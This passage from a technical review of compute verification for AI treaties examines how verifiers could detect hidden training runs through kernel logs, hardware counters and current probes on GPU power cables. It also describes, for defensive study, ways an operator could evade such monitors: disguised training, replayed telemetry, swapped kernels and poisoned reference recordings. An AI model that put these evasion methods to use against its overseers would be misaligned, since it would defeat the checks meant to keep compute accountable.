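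The launch checks are probably more useful for AI governance. Lindenmeier and colleagues show why a list of approved hashes isn't enough, using the example of a robot whose software includes several legitimate image-recognition models. An attacker who swapped the obstacle detector for another of these models could make the robot report a clear path, even though every kernel it ran would be on the approved list. WarpGuard therefore records the kernel and dimensions of each launch and compares them with a policy for the point in the CPU program that launched it. An AI operator could likewise arrange approved matrix multiplications into an unapproved training run, so the verifier would need rules about where, in what order and at what size each kernel may run.

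WarpGuard works on compiled programs, including proprietary AI libraries, without needing their source code. But Lindenmeier and colleagues tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. They also assume that the operating system, the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime can be trusted. The operator of a dedicated cluster controls all three, so using WarpGuard there would require some way to take that control away from the operator.

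### The cost of a detailed record

An overhead of 1,200% means a job takes 13 times as long, and 5,300% means 54 times. No operator would accept this slowdown on all its jobs. Rahman and Tajdari point out that Nsight Compute is a debugging tool that NVIDIA did not design for continuous monitoring. The overhead is high partly because the hardware can count only certain events together, so a profiler may have to run the same kernel repeatedly to count them all.

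A verifier could cut the average slowdown to between 1.2% and 5.3% by profiling only one decode step in a thousand. However, the profiled steps would still run 13 to 54 times slower than the others, and an operator who noticed could pause the hidden work until the profiling stopped. Sampling would work much better with a tool that the program under test can't easily detect.

Newer work suggests that high overhead comes more from particular tools than from fine-grained measurement itself. The tool presented in *XTRACE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, September 2026) records events inside a running kernel. Most earlier tools insert their measuring code before compilation. The compiler then rearranges the whole kernel around that code, so the GPU runs something quite different from the original. XTRACE inserts its code into the compiled machine code and uses only registers (the GPU's fastest storage)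 that are idle at that point.

Huang and colleagues compared XTRACE with two leading tools, Neutrino and NVIDIA's IKET, on important language-model kernels. XTRACE slowed the kernels by 0.9% to 2.8%, while the other tools slowed them by 3.8% to 75.6%. It left 94% to 98% of the original instructions unchanged, compared with 8% to 48% for the other tools. XTRACE supports 19 NVIDIA and AMD architectures, and the tests included NVIDIA's H100, its newer B300 and AMD's MI300X.

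This weakens the objection that detailed records always add too much overhead, but doesn't settle it, since the tests covered six kernels and developers normally choose which parts to trace. Unlike WAVE's counters, XTRACE gives precise timings inside a kernel, which help explain why the kernel is slow. WarpGuard might benefit more directly from XTRACE's approach, because it uses NVBit, which calls a separate measuring function at each point, and Huang and colleagues consider that too slow for performance work.

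Almusaddar and colleagues also designed a version of their system that uses dedicated hardware on the GPU itself to check counters. They tested it only in a simulation of a small GPU based on NVIDIA's old Fermi architecture, where it slowed programs by 4.6% on average and 9.2% at worst. Chips in today's data centres do not contain such a checker.

*Penrose* (Davies, 2025) proposes collecting performance counters from GPUs in ordinary use, at full speed and without changing the hardware. Davies, who works at NVIDIA, tested it over 400 hours of GPU execution with 154 applications on 32 GPUs. Penrose encrypts and combines the readings so that chip designers can study how people use GPUs without exposing individual users. A verifier, by contrast, must find out what particular GPUs did. Still, the work is evidence that the overhead of collecting counter readings can be low enough for use outside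 the laboratory.

Even a record that adds little overhead may be very large. If the model in the example launched ten kernels per layer and took 50 decode steps a second, each GPU would produce 16,000 entries a second. At 100 bytes per entry, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1.4 petabytes a day. Nearly all of it would be repetition, so a monitor could compress it heavily by storing one hash for each familiar sequence. But the verifier would have to trust the software or hardware that compressed it.

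### Names, hashes and new versions of the software

Programmers choose kernel names, so an operator who wanted to hide training could rename the optimiser kernel after something used in serving, and a monitor that matched names would accept it. Matching hashes of the machine code instead solves this problem, but any change to the code gives a new hash, even if the kernel does the same work. Updating the compiler or moving to a different GPU architecture can change the machine code of a program that nobody has edited.

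A strict list of approved hashes would therefore flag honest operators after many routine updates. Somebody would have to check each new version, because a verifier that approved new hashes automatically would also approve the disguised ones. The software may soon change even more often. Huang and colleagues gave XTRACE's measurements to a coding agent (an AI system that writes and tests programs), and it made FlashAttention-4, a widely used attention kernel, 5.2% to 13.3% faster. An operator with such agents could legitimately produce improved kernels continually.

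Programmers also increasingly fuse operations that used to be separate into one kernel, which avoids storing intermediate results and launching the next function. Huang and colleagues note that modern language-model kernels can combine computation, memory access and communication. A log with fewer entries, each covering more operations, gives a verifier less information. In principle, an operator could write one large kernel that serves users and computes gradients in the same launch. Tracing inside the kernel might still reveal the additional work, but the verifier would have to know where in the kernel to look.

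Even without fusion, general-purpose kernels are ambiguous because the same matrix multiplication function can serve a user, compute a gradient or simulate a physical system. The approved list for any large AI service would contain such functions, and an operator could build most of a training step from them. The verifier would then have to rely on launch dimensions and order, but the operator can alter these too by splitting multiplications, as in the WAVE test, or by interleaving training with serving. Each change may slow the work. I expect it would be hard to make a full training step look exactly like the declared server at this level of detail, but neither WAVE's splitting test nor the work on intruders measures how hard.

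### Watching from the operating system

A monitor in the operating system needs no changes to the GPU or to the monitored program. Linux has a facility, eBPF, that can run small monitoring programs when chosen events occur. Agarwal and Grcevski (2025), in *Auto-instrumentation for GPU performance using eBPF*, presented it to engineers as a way to monitor GPU workloads. Ingero, a company in this field, says in its blog post *Wave-Level GPU Introspection Was Already in Production (Server Side)* that these monitoring programs attach to cuLaunchKernel and cudaLaunchKernel, the functions CUDA programs call to launch a kernel.

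Such a probe can record that a program requested work from the GPU, and when, but it does not observe the GPU doing the work. Lindenmeier and colleagues explain that tracing code on the CPU cannot reveal what code the runtime loads into GPU memory or how that code executes, because the CPU treats a GPU kernel as data. A program can also package a long sequence of kernels as a CUDA graph and start them with a single call. Language-model servers often do this for decode steps, so a probe that counts calls could miss most of the kernels.

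The kernel that runs may not match the one requested. XTRACE intercepts a launch and runs a modified kernel in place of the original. Huang and colleagues do this to measure performance, but an operator could use the same technique to run different code after a monitor had logged the approved kernel. Lindenmeier and colleagues note that NVIDIA GPUs also allow programs to execute code from ordinary writable memory. A hash made when a kernel loads may therefore not cover everything that runs later.

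GPU counters measure the actual work more directly, but they are also read by software the operator controls. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* warns that this software could replay readings from an authorised job while a hidden one runs. A verifier who can't secure the software needs a measurement that doesn't pass through it, such as the current flowing into the chip.

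## Measuring power from outside the chip

A current probe clamped around a GPU's power cable measures the current through its magnetic field. The reading reaches the verifier without passing through any driver, operating system or firmware. The operator can still change the current by changing what the GPU does, but can't fabricate readings without tampering with the probe. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp argue that a better telemetry classifier can't replace this kind of measurement, because no amount of retraining protects against replayed readings.

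Rahman's own classifier depends on NVML. On the Manifund page for his next project, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, he similarly writes that flaws in NVIDIA's libraries or the operating system could let an evader insert false readings. He plans to fit a test machine with a current probe, magnetic sensors, microphones and a thermal camera. He budgets $150 for the probe.

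Kimpson and colleagues point out that a verifier could add sensors like these to existing data centres and secure them against tampering, whereas trustworthy readings from the chip itself would require protected circuits and firmware that don't yet exist. They consider power the most direct of the external signals, because every operation uses energy. *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024) describes a device that attaches to a computer's ordinary ports and detects GPU activity such as neural-network computation and video rendering.

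### Identifying supercomputer jobs from their power draw

Supercomputer administrators had reasons to identify jobs from power draw before people working on AI governance did. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to detect users who misused a shared machine, for instance to mine cryptocurrency. They put one sensor on the power supply of a 36-computer rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second while the rack ran scientific test programs.

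Six of the ten classified programs had an F-score above 0.85, and three of those had perfect scores. (The F-score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are high.) The classifier did badly on programs with a fairly constant power draw, and it found only 3% of one such program's samples.

A rack usually runs several jobs at once, so Copos and Peisert also simulated this by adding recordings together. Accuracy fell as they added more jobs, but programs that used a lot of power remained easy to identify. One still had precision and recall of about 93% with ten other programs in the background. This is encouraging for a verifier looking for large training runs, although the computers in this rack had no GPUs.

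*Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024) covers a much larger scale, with about 200,000 jobs that ran on the Summit supercomputer in 2021. The researchers averaged each job's power draw over ten-second intervals and grouped the jobs by the shape of the resulting curve. About 60,000 jobs fell into 119 usable groups, and the rest fell into groups that were too small or too mixed to use.

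A classifier could assign a job to the right one of the 119 groups 86% of the time. When trained on nine months of jobs, it was 92% accurate over the next month but only 49% accurate over the next three months. A separate version that could also label a job as unfamiliar did so correctly for 82% to 91% of new kinds of job. A verifier would therefore need to keep updating its recordings, even if nobody was trying to mislead it.

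These systems did not face users trying to mislead them. Copos and Peisert explicitly excluded evasion from their study, and Karimi and colleagues wanted to save energy. More recent work on GPUs has similar aims. *Minos* (2026) presents a method that groups 18 GPU workloads by their behaviour and predicts their power draw with a mean error of 4%, so that clusters with limited power can run more efficiently.

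### 1,610 recordings from one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, published in September 2026, included an operator who does try to mislead the verifier. They clamped a Rogowski coil around the auxiliary power cable of an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU on a plug-in card. The coil is a loop that produces a voltage when the current in the cable changes. This one doesn't respond to changes slower than 34 Hz, so it records faster fluctuations in the current but not its average level.

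Each recording lasts five seconds. At the nominal sampling rate of 10 MHz, that gives about 49 million measurements.

| What the GPU ran | Recordings |
|---|---:|
| Inference with 17 language models | 170 |
| Full fine-tuning of the same models | 170 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 170 |
| Training with gradient accumulation (several small batches before each optimiser update) | 170 |
| 25 non-AI workloads | 250 |
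| Training in four kinds of disguise | 680 |

The models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters. For each model, Gargiulo and Kulp used the same batch size for inference as for ordinary training, so the classifier couldn't distinguish the two by the amount of text in each batch. The inference recordings include only forward passes over whole texts, as in prefill, and no decode. The non-AI workloads are mostly single operations in a loop, such as sorting, copying memory or computing Fourier transforms, and one of the 25 is an idle GPU. A complete physics simulation might have a quite different power trace from any of these.

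The classifier was a pair of random forests that divided the task as in the telemetry study. They used 30 features of each recording, none of which depended on the absolute strength of the signal. In the main test, Gargiulo and Kulp tried the classifier only on language models that were not in its training data.

The classifier correctly labeled 97% of the undisguised recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. The classifier's macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, was 0.955. This average gives each class equal weight, so it shows that the classifier didn't reach 97% simply by doing well on the largest class.

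### Why a slow signal is enough

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's fluctuation occurs at each frequency. In these recordings, nearly all of it occurred below 20 kHz. The typical share above 20 kHz was about 0.4% for inference and for the forward and backward passes of training, and 1.5% for the optimiser update. The phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz. Kimpson later got similar results with a far smaller model on the same type of GPU, with 99.3% of a training recording's variance below 20 kHz.

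The likely explanation is that a power cable carries only a smoothed version of the chip's activity. Capacitors and voltage regulators on the card absorb changes in demand as fast as the GPU's clock, which ticks more than a billion times a second. Slower patterns still reach the cable, because the GPU alternates between kernels that do a lot of arithmetic and kernels that mostly move data, then repeats the sequence for the next layer or training step. These patterns last from a fraction of a millisecond to a second or more. The coil can't measure the slowest ones directly, but the strength of the faster fluctuations rises and falls with them, so some of the classifier's features measure that strength in two-millisecond intervals.

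Gargiulo and Kulp discarded more and more of the data to test how fast a verifier would need to sample. A recording can capture frequencies up to half its sampling rate.

| Samples per second | Highest frequency captured | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9,766,000 | 4.9 MHz | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 1,221,000 | 611 kHz | 95.8% | 0.944 |
| 305,000 | 153 kHz | 96.1% | 0.948 |
| 76,000 | 38 kHz | 92.1% | 0.901 |
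| 38,000 | 19 kHz | 94.6% | 0.928 |

The classifier was more accurate at the lowest sampling rate than at the next one up, so differences of two or three points in this table probably don't mean much. Even at 38,000 samples a second, slower than an ordinary music recording, it lost only about two points of accuracy.

The sampling rate greatly affects how much data monitoring produces. At two bytes per sample, continuously recording the 10,000 GPUs in the running example would produce about 17 petabytes a day at the highest rate and about 66 terabytes a day at the lowest.

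### The optimiser update

Gargiulo and Kulp identify the optimiser update as the part of training that stands out most. It never occurs in inference, and it loads the chip very differently from the forward and backward passes before it.

In most of these recordings, each training step processed eight texts of 512 tokens. At that size, the forward and backward passes of an ordinary model perform roughly 25,000 arithmetic operations per weight, while the update needs perhaps a dozen. But the update also has to read every weight and gradient from memory, usually along with some stored statistics, and write the results back, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of it. The current fluctuates less than during the passes, and more of the remaining fluctuation is at low frequencies.

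Training also differs from inference in having a backward pass, but the update is easier to recognise because a backward pass consists largely of the same kind of matrix multiplication as a forward pass. Decode might be harder to tell apart from an update, because both spend much of their time waiting for memory. The experiment can't show whether the classifier would confuse them.

Gargiulo and Kulp chose settings that ensured every training recording contained at least one complete update. In the slowest cases they list, updates came 1.24 seconds apart. Each step of a large run can take much longer, so some five-second windows would contain no update. A verifier could solve this by recording for longer.

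### Four disguises and a second test

The four disguises rearrange training to make its power signal look more like inference. One breaks up the optimiser update, one slows the work down, and one mixes real training with decoy inference. The fourth, diluted LoRA, hides small LoRA updates in a long stream of inference.

All of them slow training down. They processed between 28% and 69% fewer training tokens per second than full fine-tuning of the same model. With similar slowdowns, the hidden run on 1,000 GPUs would need between 75 and 176 days to reach the treaty's threshold, instead of 54.

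Gargiulo and Kulp tested three versions of the classifier. They trained the first only on undisguised work. They trained the second on three of the four disguises as well, and tested it on the fourth. The training data for both versions included recordings of all 17 language models. They trained the third on all four disguises, but not on the language model used in the test.

| What ran | Trained on undisguised work only | Disguise missing from training data | Model missing from training data |
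|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Broken-up optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed training | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Training mixed with decoys | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with the second test | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The percentages are detection rates. Each range is a 95% interval for the average across the 17 models, so individual models could fall outside it. As in the telemetry study, training the classifier on some disguises made it much better at detecting most unfamiliar ones. Diluted LoRA remained difficult to detect because its update takes up only about 1% of the recording. Most of the classifier's features describe the whole recording, and such a brief event hardly changes them.

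Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a second test that looks for the update itself. It measures the strength of the fluctuations throughout the recording and finds the quietest 20 milliseconds:

dip depth = 1 − (average strength in the quietest 20 milliseconds) / (median strength over the recording)

A recording with no dip scores close to 0. Diluted LoRA typically scored about 0.68, so the signal fell to about a third of its usual strength. An idle moment would also produce a dip, but an idle GPU's signal is mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz, so the test also requires more than half of the power in the dip to be below 10 kHz. If the classifier labels a recording as inference but the recording meets both conditions, the second test changes the label to training.

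This raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98%, even when the classifier hadn't trained on that disguise. However, Gargiulo and Kulp designed the second test specifically to catch diluted LoRA. The result shows that a verifier can detect this disguise once it knows what to look for, but it is much weaker evidence that the verifier could detect a disguise it hasn't anticipated.

The second test may also need faster sampling than the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp tried the lower rates only on undisguised recordings. At 38,000 samples a second, a recorder couldn't properly measure the 500 kHz tone that helps identify an idle GPU.

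The second test's false alarm rate is also hard to estimate. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold for the dip so that the test wouldn't relabel any of the 420 inference and non-AI recordings. When they set it on some recordings and checked it on others, the test did add false alarms. The sample is also too small to establish a very low rate. Even if all 420 recordings were independent, finding no errors would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%, which would mean more than a million false flags a day from 10,000 GPUs.

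Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe is substantially harder to evade than telemetry because it captures more detail. Telemetry's 43% detection rate for the hardest disguise isn't directly comparable with the probe's 98%. Rahman and Tajdari designed the telemetry disguise using the internals of their classifier, and the 98% depends on a test built for the disguise it caught.

### Installing the probe and interpreting its signal

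A verifier needs physical access to install a probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would probably also need a continuous presence on site. It would also have to make sure that nobody moved the probe or altered its output. Coils for 10,000 GPUs would cost $1.5 million at $150 each, not including the recording equipment and installation.

The H200 NVL is also unusually easy to measure because it has its own power cable. Many GPUs in large training clusters are modules that plug directly into a circuit board, with no separate cable to clamp. Kimpson notes that a probe on the H200 NVL's auxiliary cable still misses the current that the card draws through its PCIe slot.

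The classifier identifies the type of work but not its amount. It would give the same label to five seconds of a small permitted fine-tuning job and five seconds of a prohibited run on thousands of GPUs. A verifier could add up the flagged windows to find how long each GPU had been training, but not how many operations it had performed. A coil that doesn't detect steady current also can't measure total energy, which Kimpson and colleagues use to bound the amount of hidden computation.

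### The same classifiers on new recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp used only one H200, and they say other devices and chip designs remain to be tested. They are somewhat encouraged that the telemetry classifier worked on GPU models missing from its training data. But Kimpson's results suggest that new recordings can cause problems even with the same type of GPU.

Kimpson applied two of their published classifiers to his own recordings, made with the same types of GPU and probe but a much smaller language model. The classifier trained on disguised workloads detected all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but it also labelled every window of genuine prefill as training. The classifier trained only on undisguised workloads mislabelled 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the three hidden runs.

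Kimpson also made 300 new recordings following Gargiulo and Kulp's design and fitted a classifier to them. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.933 on kinds of work held out from those recordings, close to the original result. But on his main recordings, it too flagged all of the prefill, and it detected only 0.6% of the windows from the hidden run that the undisguised-only classifier had missed.

The differences in model size, sampling rate and filtering may explain some of these failures. A real verifier would face similar differences, and it would have no labelled examples of hidden training on the operator's chips, so it could not tell which way its classifier was failing. It could reduce the problem by recording the declared work on the operator's own GPUs, as the signature check does.

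## Comparing signals with recordings of declared work

The signature check avoids the problem of unfamiliar recordings because the verifier makes its own, on the operator's chips.

### Two ways to use the same signal

Scher and Thiergart call the classifier the default approach. One country would run many workloads on its own chips, fit a classifier to the signals, and apply it to another country's data centre. They doubt this would work between countries. The other country might use different model architectures, different software or even chips of its own design. It could also run code designed to imitate permitted work. In their illustrative figures, training keeps a chip 40% busy and inference keeps it 20% busy, so an operator could hide the difference by training at half speed.

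The alternative is the signature check, in which inspectors see the operator's code only while they record permitted work or if the signal later stops matching the recording. One signature might cover inference with Llama 3 70B on a cluster of 128 H100s.

Only this second approach directly tests whether a cluster runs nothing but approved workloads. If the undeclared physics simulation's signal differed from that of the declared work, this approach would flag the simulation, which even a perfect training classifier would let through.

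A few recorded signatures could cover most of what a cluster does, because Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to run a small number of popular models. They also expect a signature to depend very little on the content of the data. A model should draw power in much the same way whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record its signature on harmless questions and never see the sensitive ones.

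Inspectors would still see the code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live on site, with restricted communication to their home country, until the secrets they had learned were out of date, which could take months or a couple of years. They would need to return for every new type of workload, and might struggle to confirm that the code they read was the code that ran. Baker and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the verifier records permitted work on its own hardware. This needs less access to the operator's chips, but signatures recorded on the verifier's chips then have to hold for the operator's, which is one of the weaknesses of the default approach.

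### Templates in nuclear warhead verification

Arms-control researchers have faced a similar choice. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning its design. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes two ways to do this. The attribute approach tests for properties that warheads have in common. Russian scientists, with American support, built one such system, which checked that an object contained more than 2 kg of plutonium and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. The template approach measures the radiation fingerprint of a reference warhead and checks whether later objects match it.

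A classifier is more like the attribute approach, and a signature check is more like the template approach. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates more robust against cheating. Templates also suit agreements under which inspectors measure many items of the same type, which would be comparable to checking thousands of GPUs serving one model. A template doesn't have to be very detailed. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) notes that one successful American system needs only 16 numbers, one for each range of gamma-ray energies.

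The hard part is making sure the reference warhead is genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that the value of every template measurement depends on this. In one solution, described in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), inspectors make a surprise visit and pick a random warhead from a deployed missile. That warhead is probably real, because the country's nuclear deterrent depends on real warheads on its missiles.

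The operator of a GPU cluster has no comparable reason to be honest. If inspectors picked a GPU at random during a surprise visit, it might be serving users and training a hidden model at the same time, and the recording would include both. A verifier therefore needs another way to confirm that a reference contains only declared work. A reference for AI work also goes out of date sooner than one for a warhead.

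### Recording one H200 for 23.4 hours

Kimpson found no earlier experiment on a signature check that used measurements from outside the chip. He clamped a current probe to the power cable of one H200 NVL and recorded 62 runs, 23.4 hours in total, at about 200,000 samples a second. All the AI workloads used the same language model, which has 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time.

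The undeclared work included ordinary training, some non-AI computation, and training that he disguised in five ways. In time-sharing, the GPU alternated between training and inference. In co-location, training ran as a second program alongside inference and used the spare capacity. Two other disguises altered the timing of the training steps, and the fifth lowered the GPU's power limit.

Kimpson divided the signal into five-second windows and reduced each window to 25 features, none of which depended on the signal's absolute strength. He then fitted an isolation forest to 680 windows of declared work: 340 of decode, 170 of prefill and 170 of idle. An isolation forest is a one-class model, which learns from examples of a single category and scores how unusual anything else is.

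An isolation forest consists of many decision trees, 500 in this case. Each tree picks a feature at random, splits the examples at a random value of it, and repeats this until most examples are on their own. An unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few splits. The score compares the number of splits, averaged over the trees, with the number that is typical for a sample of that size:

score = 2^(−average splits / typical splits)

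A window scores 0.5 if it takes the typical number of splits, and about 0.63 if it takes two thirds as many. A higher score means the window is less like the declared work.

The verifier also has to decide which scores are high enough to flag. Kimpson used a second set of recordings for this, again containing only declared work:

τ = Q₁₋α(scores of the second set), with α = 0.05

Here τ is the threshold and Q₀.₉₅ is the 95% quantile, the value that 95% of the scores fall below. The second set must be separate because a forest usually gives lower scores to the examples it learned from, and a threshold based on those scores would be too strict for new declared work.

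Suppose the second set has 21 windows. The 95% quantile is then the 20th-lowest score. If the two highest scores are 0.62 and 0.66, the threshold is 0.62. A later window that scores 0.58 passes, and the verifier flags one that scores 0.68. Kimpson's second set had 340 windows, half decode and half idle, and gave a threshold of 0.629.

The monitor starts a new window every second and raises an alarm when it flags three out of five consecutive windows. The alarm ends after five unflagged windows in a row. Each window overlaps the next by four seconds, so one brief disturbance can affect several of them. The three-out-of-five rule therefore gives less protection against false alarms than it would if the windows didn't overlap.

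### What the check detected

The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of the windows of every other disguise, although the forest had not been trained on any of these disguises. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows on a separate test day.

Kimpson also ran the monitor continuously over the test day, which included 192 episodes of time-shared training hidden inside declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. He excluded four that the recording cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 of these, an alarm was already on when the episode began. The remaining 141 each triggered a new alarm, a median of 3.0 seconds after the first training step.

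These results held across all the settings tested. Kimpson varied α from 1% to 10%, and separately varied the alarm rule from two flags in three windows to five flags in five windows. In every case, the monitor detected all 188 episodes and raised at most two false alarms on decode and four on idle.

With the standard settings, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The test included only 0.475 hours of declared decode and no declared prefill. The monitor raised no false alarms during decode, but with so little data the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 6.3 an hour, the upper limit of Kimpson's 95% bound. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, where the true rate falls in that range would decide whether the system is usable.

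Another weakness is that Kimpson measured the detection rates for individual disguises on recordings from the development stage, and the test day included no co-located training. Only the false-positive rates and the continuous monitor's results come from held-out data.

### Was the improvement due to the signature check?

Kimpson compared the signature check with three versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, using the same rule to set the threshold each time. The table shows how well each detected the hardest hidden run, in which training and inference ran side by side with no pauses.

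| Detector | What it learned from | Hidden training detected | Decode wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Signature check | Declared work | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier with disguises | Declared work, ordinary training, other disguises, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% |
| Classifier without disguises | Declared work, ordinary training, non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier fitted to separate recordings | Inference, training and non-AI work recorded to the earlier study's design | 0.6% | 0% |

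The second classifier in the table was trained without any examples of disguised training, yet it detected this run perfectly. The version trained with disguised examples also found all 188 episodes on the test day. Its weakest result was 76%, on a run with altered step timing, and it raised three false alarms during the 0.475 hours of decode.

So when a classifier has examples of the declared work on the monitored GPU, it does nearly as well as the signature check. Both successful classifiers had such examples, which a verifier using the default approach would normally lack. The last classifier may have failed because it lacked them, but its recordings also differed in workload design, and Kimpson warns against using its failure to rank the two approaches. The experiment is better evidence for recording an operator's own work than for any particular way of analysing the recordings.

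The signature check still has a practical advantage, because even the classifier without disguises needs labelled examples of training on the operator's chips, and an operator might refuse to provide them or provide unrepresentative ones.

Its margin was also thin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and undeclared ones between 0.66 and 0.71. The overlap came entirely from the first window of each decode run, so a verifier might remove it by treating start-up separately. But the lowest score in the hardest hidden run was only 0.03 above the threshold, and the threshold moved when Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set it.

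### Loud and silent failures

A signature check can only be as good as its reference recordings, which here are the set that the forest learns from and the set that determines the threshold. Kimpson changed each set to see what would happen if a verifier recorded the declared work badly.

Suppose an honest operator declares decode, prefill and idle time, but the inspectors record only decode. When Kimpson set up the monitor this way, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. He calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless until somebody repairs the reference, but the constant alarms make the problem obvious.

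The other kind of failure is worse. Kimpson kept the forest trained only on decode but included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold. The forest gave idle windows very high scores because its training data contained none, and these scores raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. In the small example above, if five of the 21 windows were idle and scored about 0.8, the threshold would also be about 0.8, and the suspicious window, at 0.68, would fall well below it.

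The monitor now missed all 188 training episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have thought everything was fine. Kimpson calls this a silent failure. A long period without alarms is therefore evidence of compliance only if the verifier has some other reason to believe the monitor works.

A dishonest operator could try to cause a silent failure by running undeclared work while the verifier makes the recordings. Kimpson found that if either part of the reference included training, the monitor could miss later training, again without raising any alarms on declared work. This is the same problem as a fake reference warhead, and better statistics alone won't solve it.

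### Making a reference that a verifier can trust

Kimpson's first remedy is for the verifier to witness the recording under conditions that prevent the operator from training. His own reference was trustworthy only because he ran the workloads himself. This is probably the hardest requirement for a real verifier, which has to know everything a GPU is running for at least the length of the recording. A classifier trained elsewhere could screen the recordings for hidden training, but the obvious candidate, the version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier trained on disguised workloads, mislabelled all of Kimpson's prefill.

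The verifier should also record over several sessions. In an exploratory test, Kimpson made small references from about four minutes of a single decode run. On average, they flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of decode from other days. The full reference included decode from three different days. Across five decode runs over five days, it flagged only five of 850 windows, each the first in its run.

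Before relying on a monitor, the verifier can test it on declared work left out of the reference recordings. The test shows how often the monitor would wrongly flag an honest operator's work, and may reveal a workload that the inspectors forgot to record. It wouldn't reveal a threshold that was too high, because the monitor would then accept almost any work, including the declared work used in the test.

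For that, the verifier needs a positive control, which is work it knows the monitor should flag. Kimpson used ordinary training. The properly built monitor flagged 100% of it, while the silent one flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed the fault. But an easy control can give false reassurance. Some of the monitors Kimpson had blinded to co-located training still flagged ordinary training almost every time. The control has to be as hard to distinguish from declared work as the hidden training the verifier is worried about.

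This reduces the method's main advantage. The verifier can build the monitor without examples of disguised training, but it needs some to check that the monitor works, so it still has to think about likely disguises.

### An alarm means "undeclared"

An alarm shows only that the GPU is doing something unlike the recordings. In Kimpson's experiment, training and non-AI work received similar scores, so a high score did little to distinguish training from a physics simulation. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier never raised an alarm. Both results were correct, because the work was unlike the recordings but was not training.

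An alarm also does not show that anyone has produced a new model, because the check flagged every window of a run that performed all the steps of training but discarded each update to the weights.

Kimpson compares these alarms to anomalies in nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to detect diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept these checks on all their peaceful nuclear activities (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). Inspectors investigate anomalies but don't treat them as proof of a violation. According to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report for a programme that assists the agency, anomalies normally have innocent causes, and the purpose of the inquiry is to determine their significance.

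An AI operator could likewise have made a mistake in its declaration or needed to run an urgent repair job. A verifier could run a classifier on the flagged windows and start with those that looked most like training. But it would eventually need more information from the operator, which might be hard to get. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses automatic checks on chips, warns that a developer may not want to reveal its real workload even to clear itself of a false accusation. Scher and Thiergart leave open how much access inspectors should have after an alarm. Unless an agreement settles this in advance, an operator could answer every alarm by claiming the explanation is confidential.

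### From three workloads to a working service

Kimpson tested only three declared workloads, all from one small model on one GPU. A commercial service might run dozens of models, with prompts of varying length and load that changes through the day, and the verifier would have to record all of this. A single forest can cover several workloads, as Kimpson's did, so the verifier wouldn't need a separate monitor for each. But he did not test how much more recording a longer declaration would require.

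Accuracy might also suffer. Each workload added to the reference widens the range of signals that the monitor accepts, which could leave more room for hidden work. The lowest-scoring hidden window is already only 0.03 from the threshold. An agreement could limit the problem by restricting monitored GPUs to a few standard workloads, if operators would accept that.

Frontier training also runs on many GPUs at once. Scher and Thiergart intend their signatures for whole clusters, but they don't know whether the same model would have a similar signature on 16 GPUs and on 128. Kimpson's experiment can't show whether it would.

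He chose the five disguises in his experiment in advance and did not adjust them after finding out which windows the monitor flagged, so the experiment did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The recordings also don't include diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise for classifiers in earlier studies. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an operator who doesn't mind being caught could keep modifying a prohibited workload until a check accepted it. An operator who wanted to stay hidden and didn't know the details of the check would risk detection with every attempt. In the simulations of *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the most successful attack escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Those simulations concern the power draw of a whole data centre, so their numbers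 don't apply to a probe on one GPU.

Even a perfect match probably wouldn't show which weights the operator was using. Telemetry and kernel logs have the same limit. To detect a substituted model with the same architecture, a verifier has to check the results of the computation.

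## Re-running samples of the work

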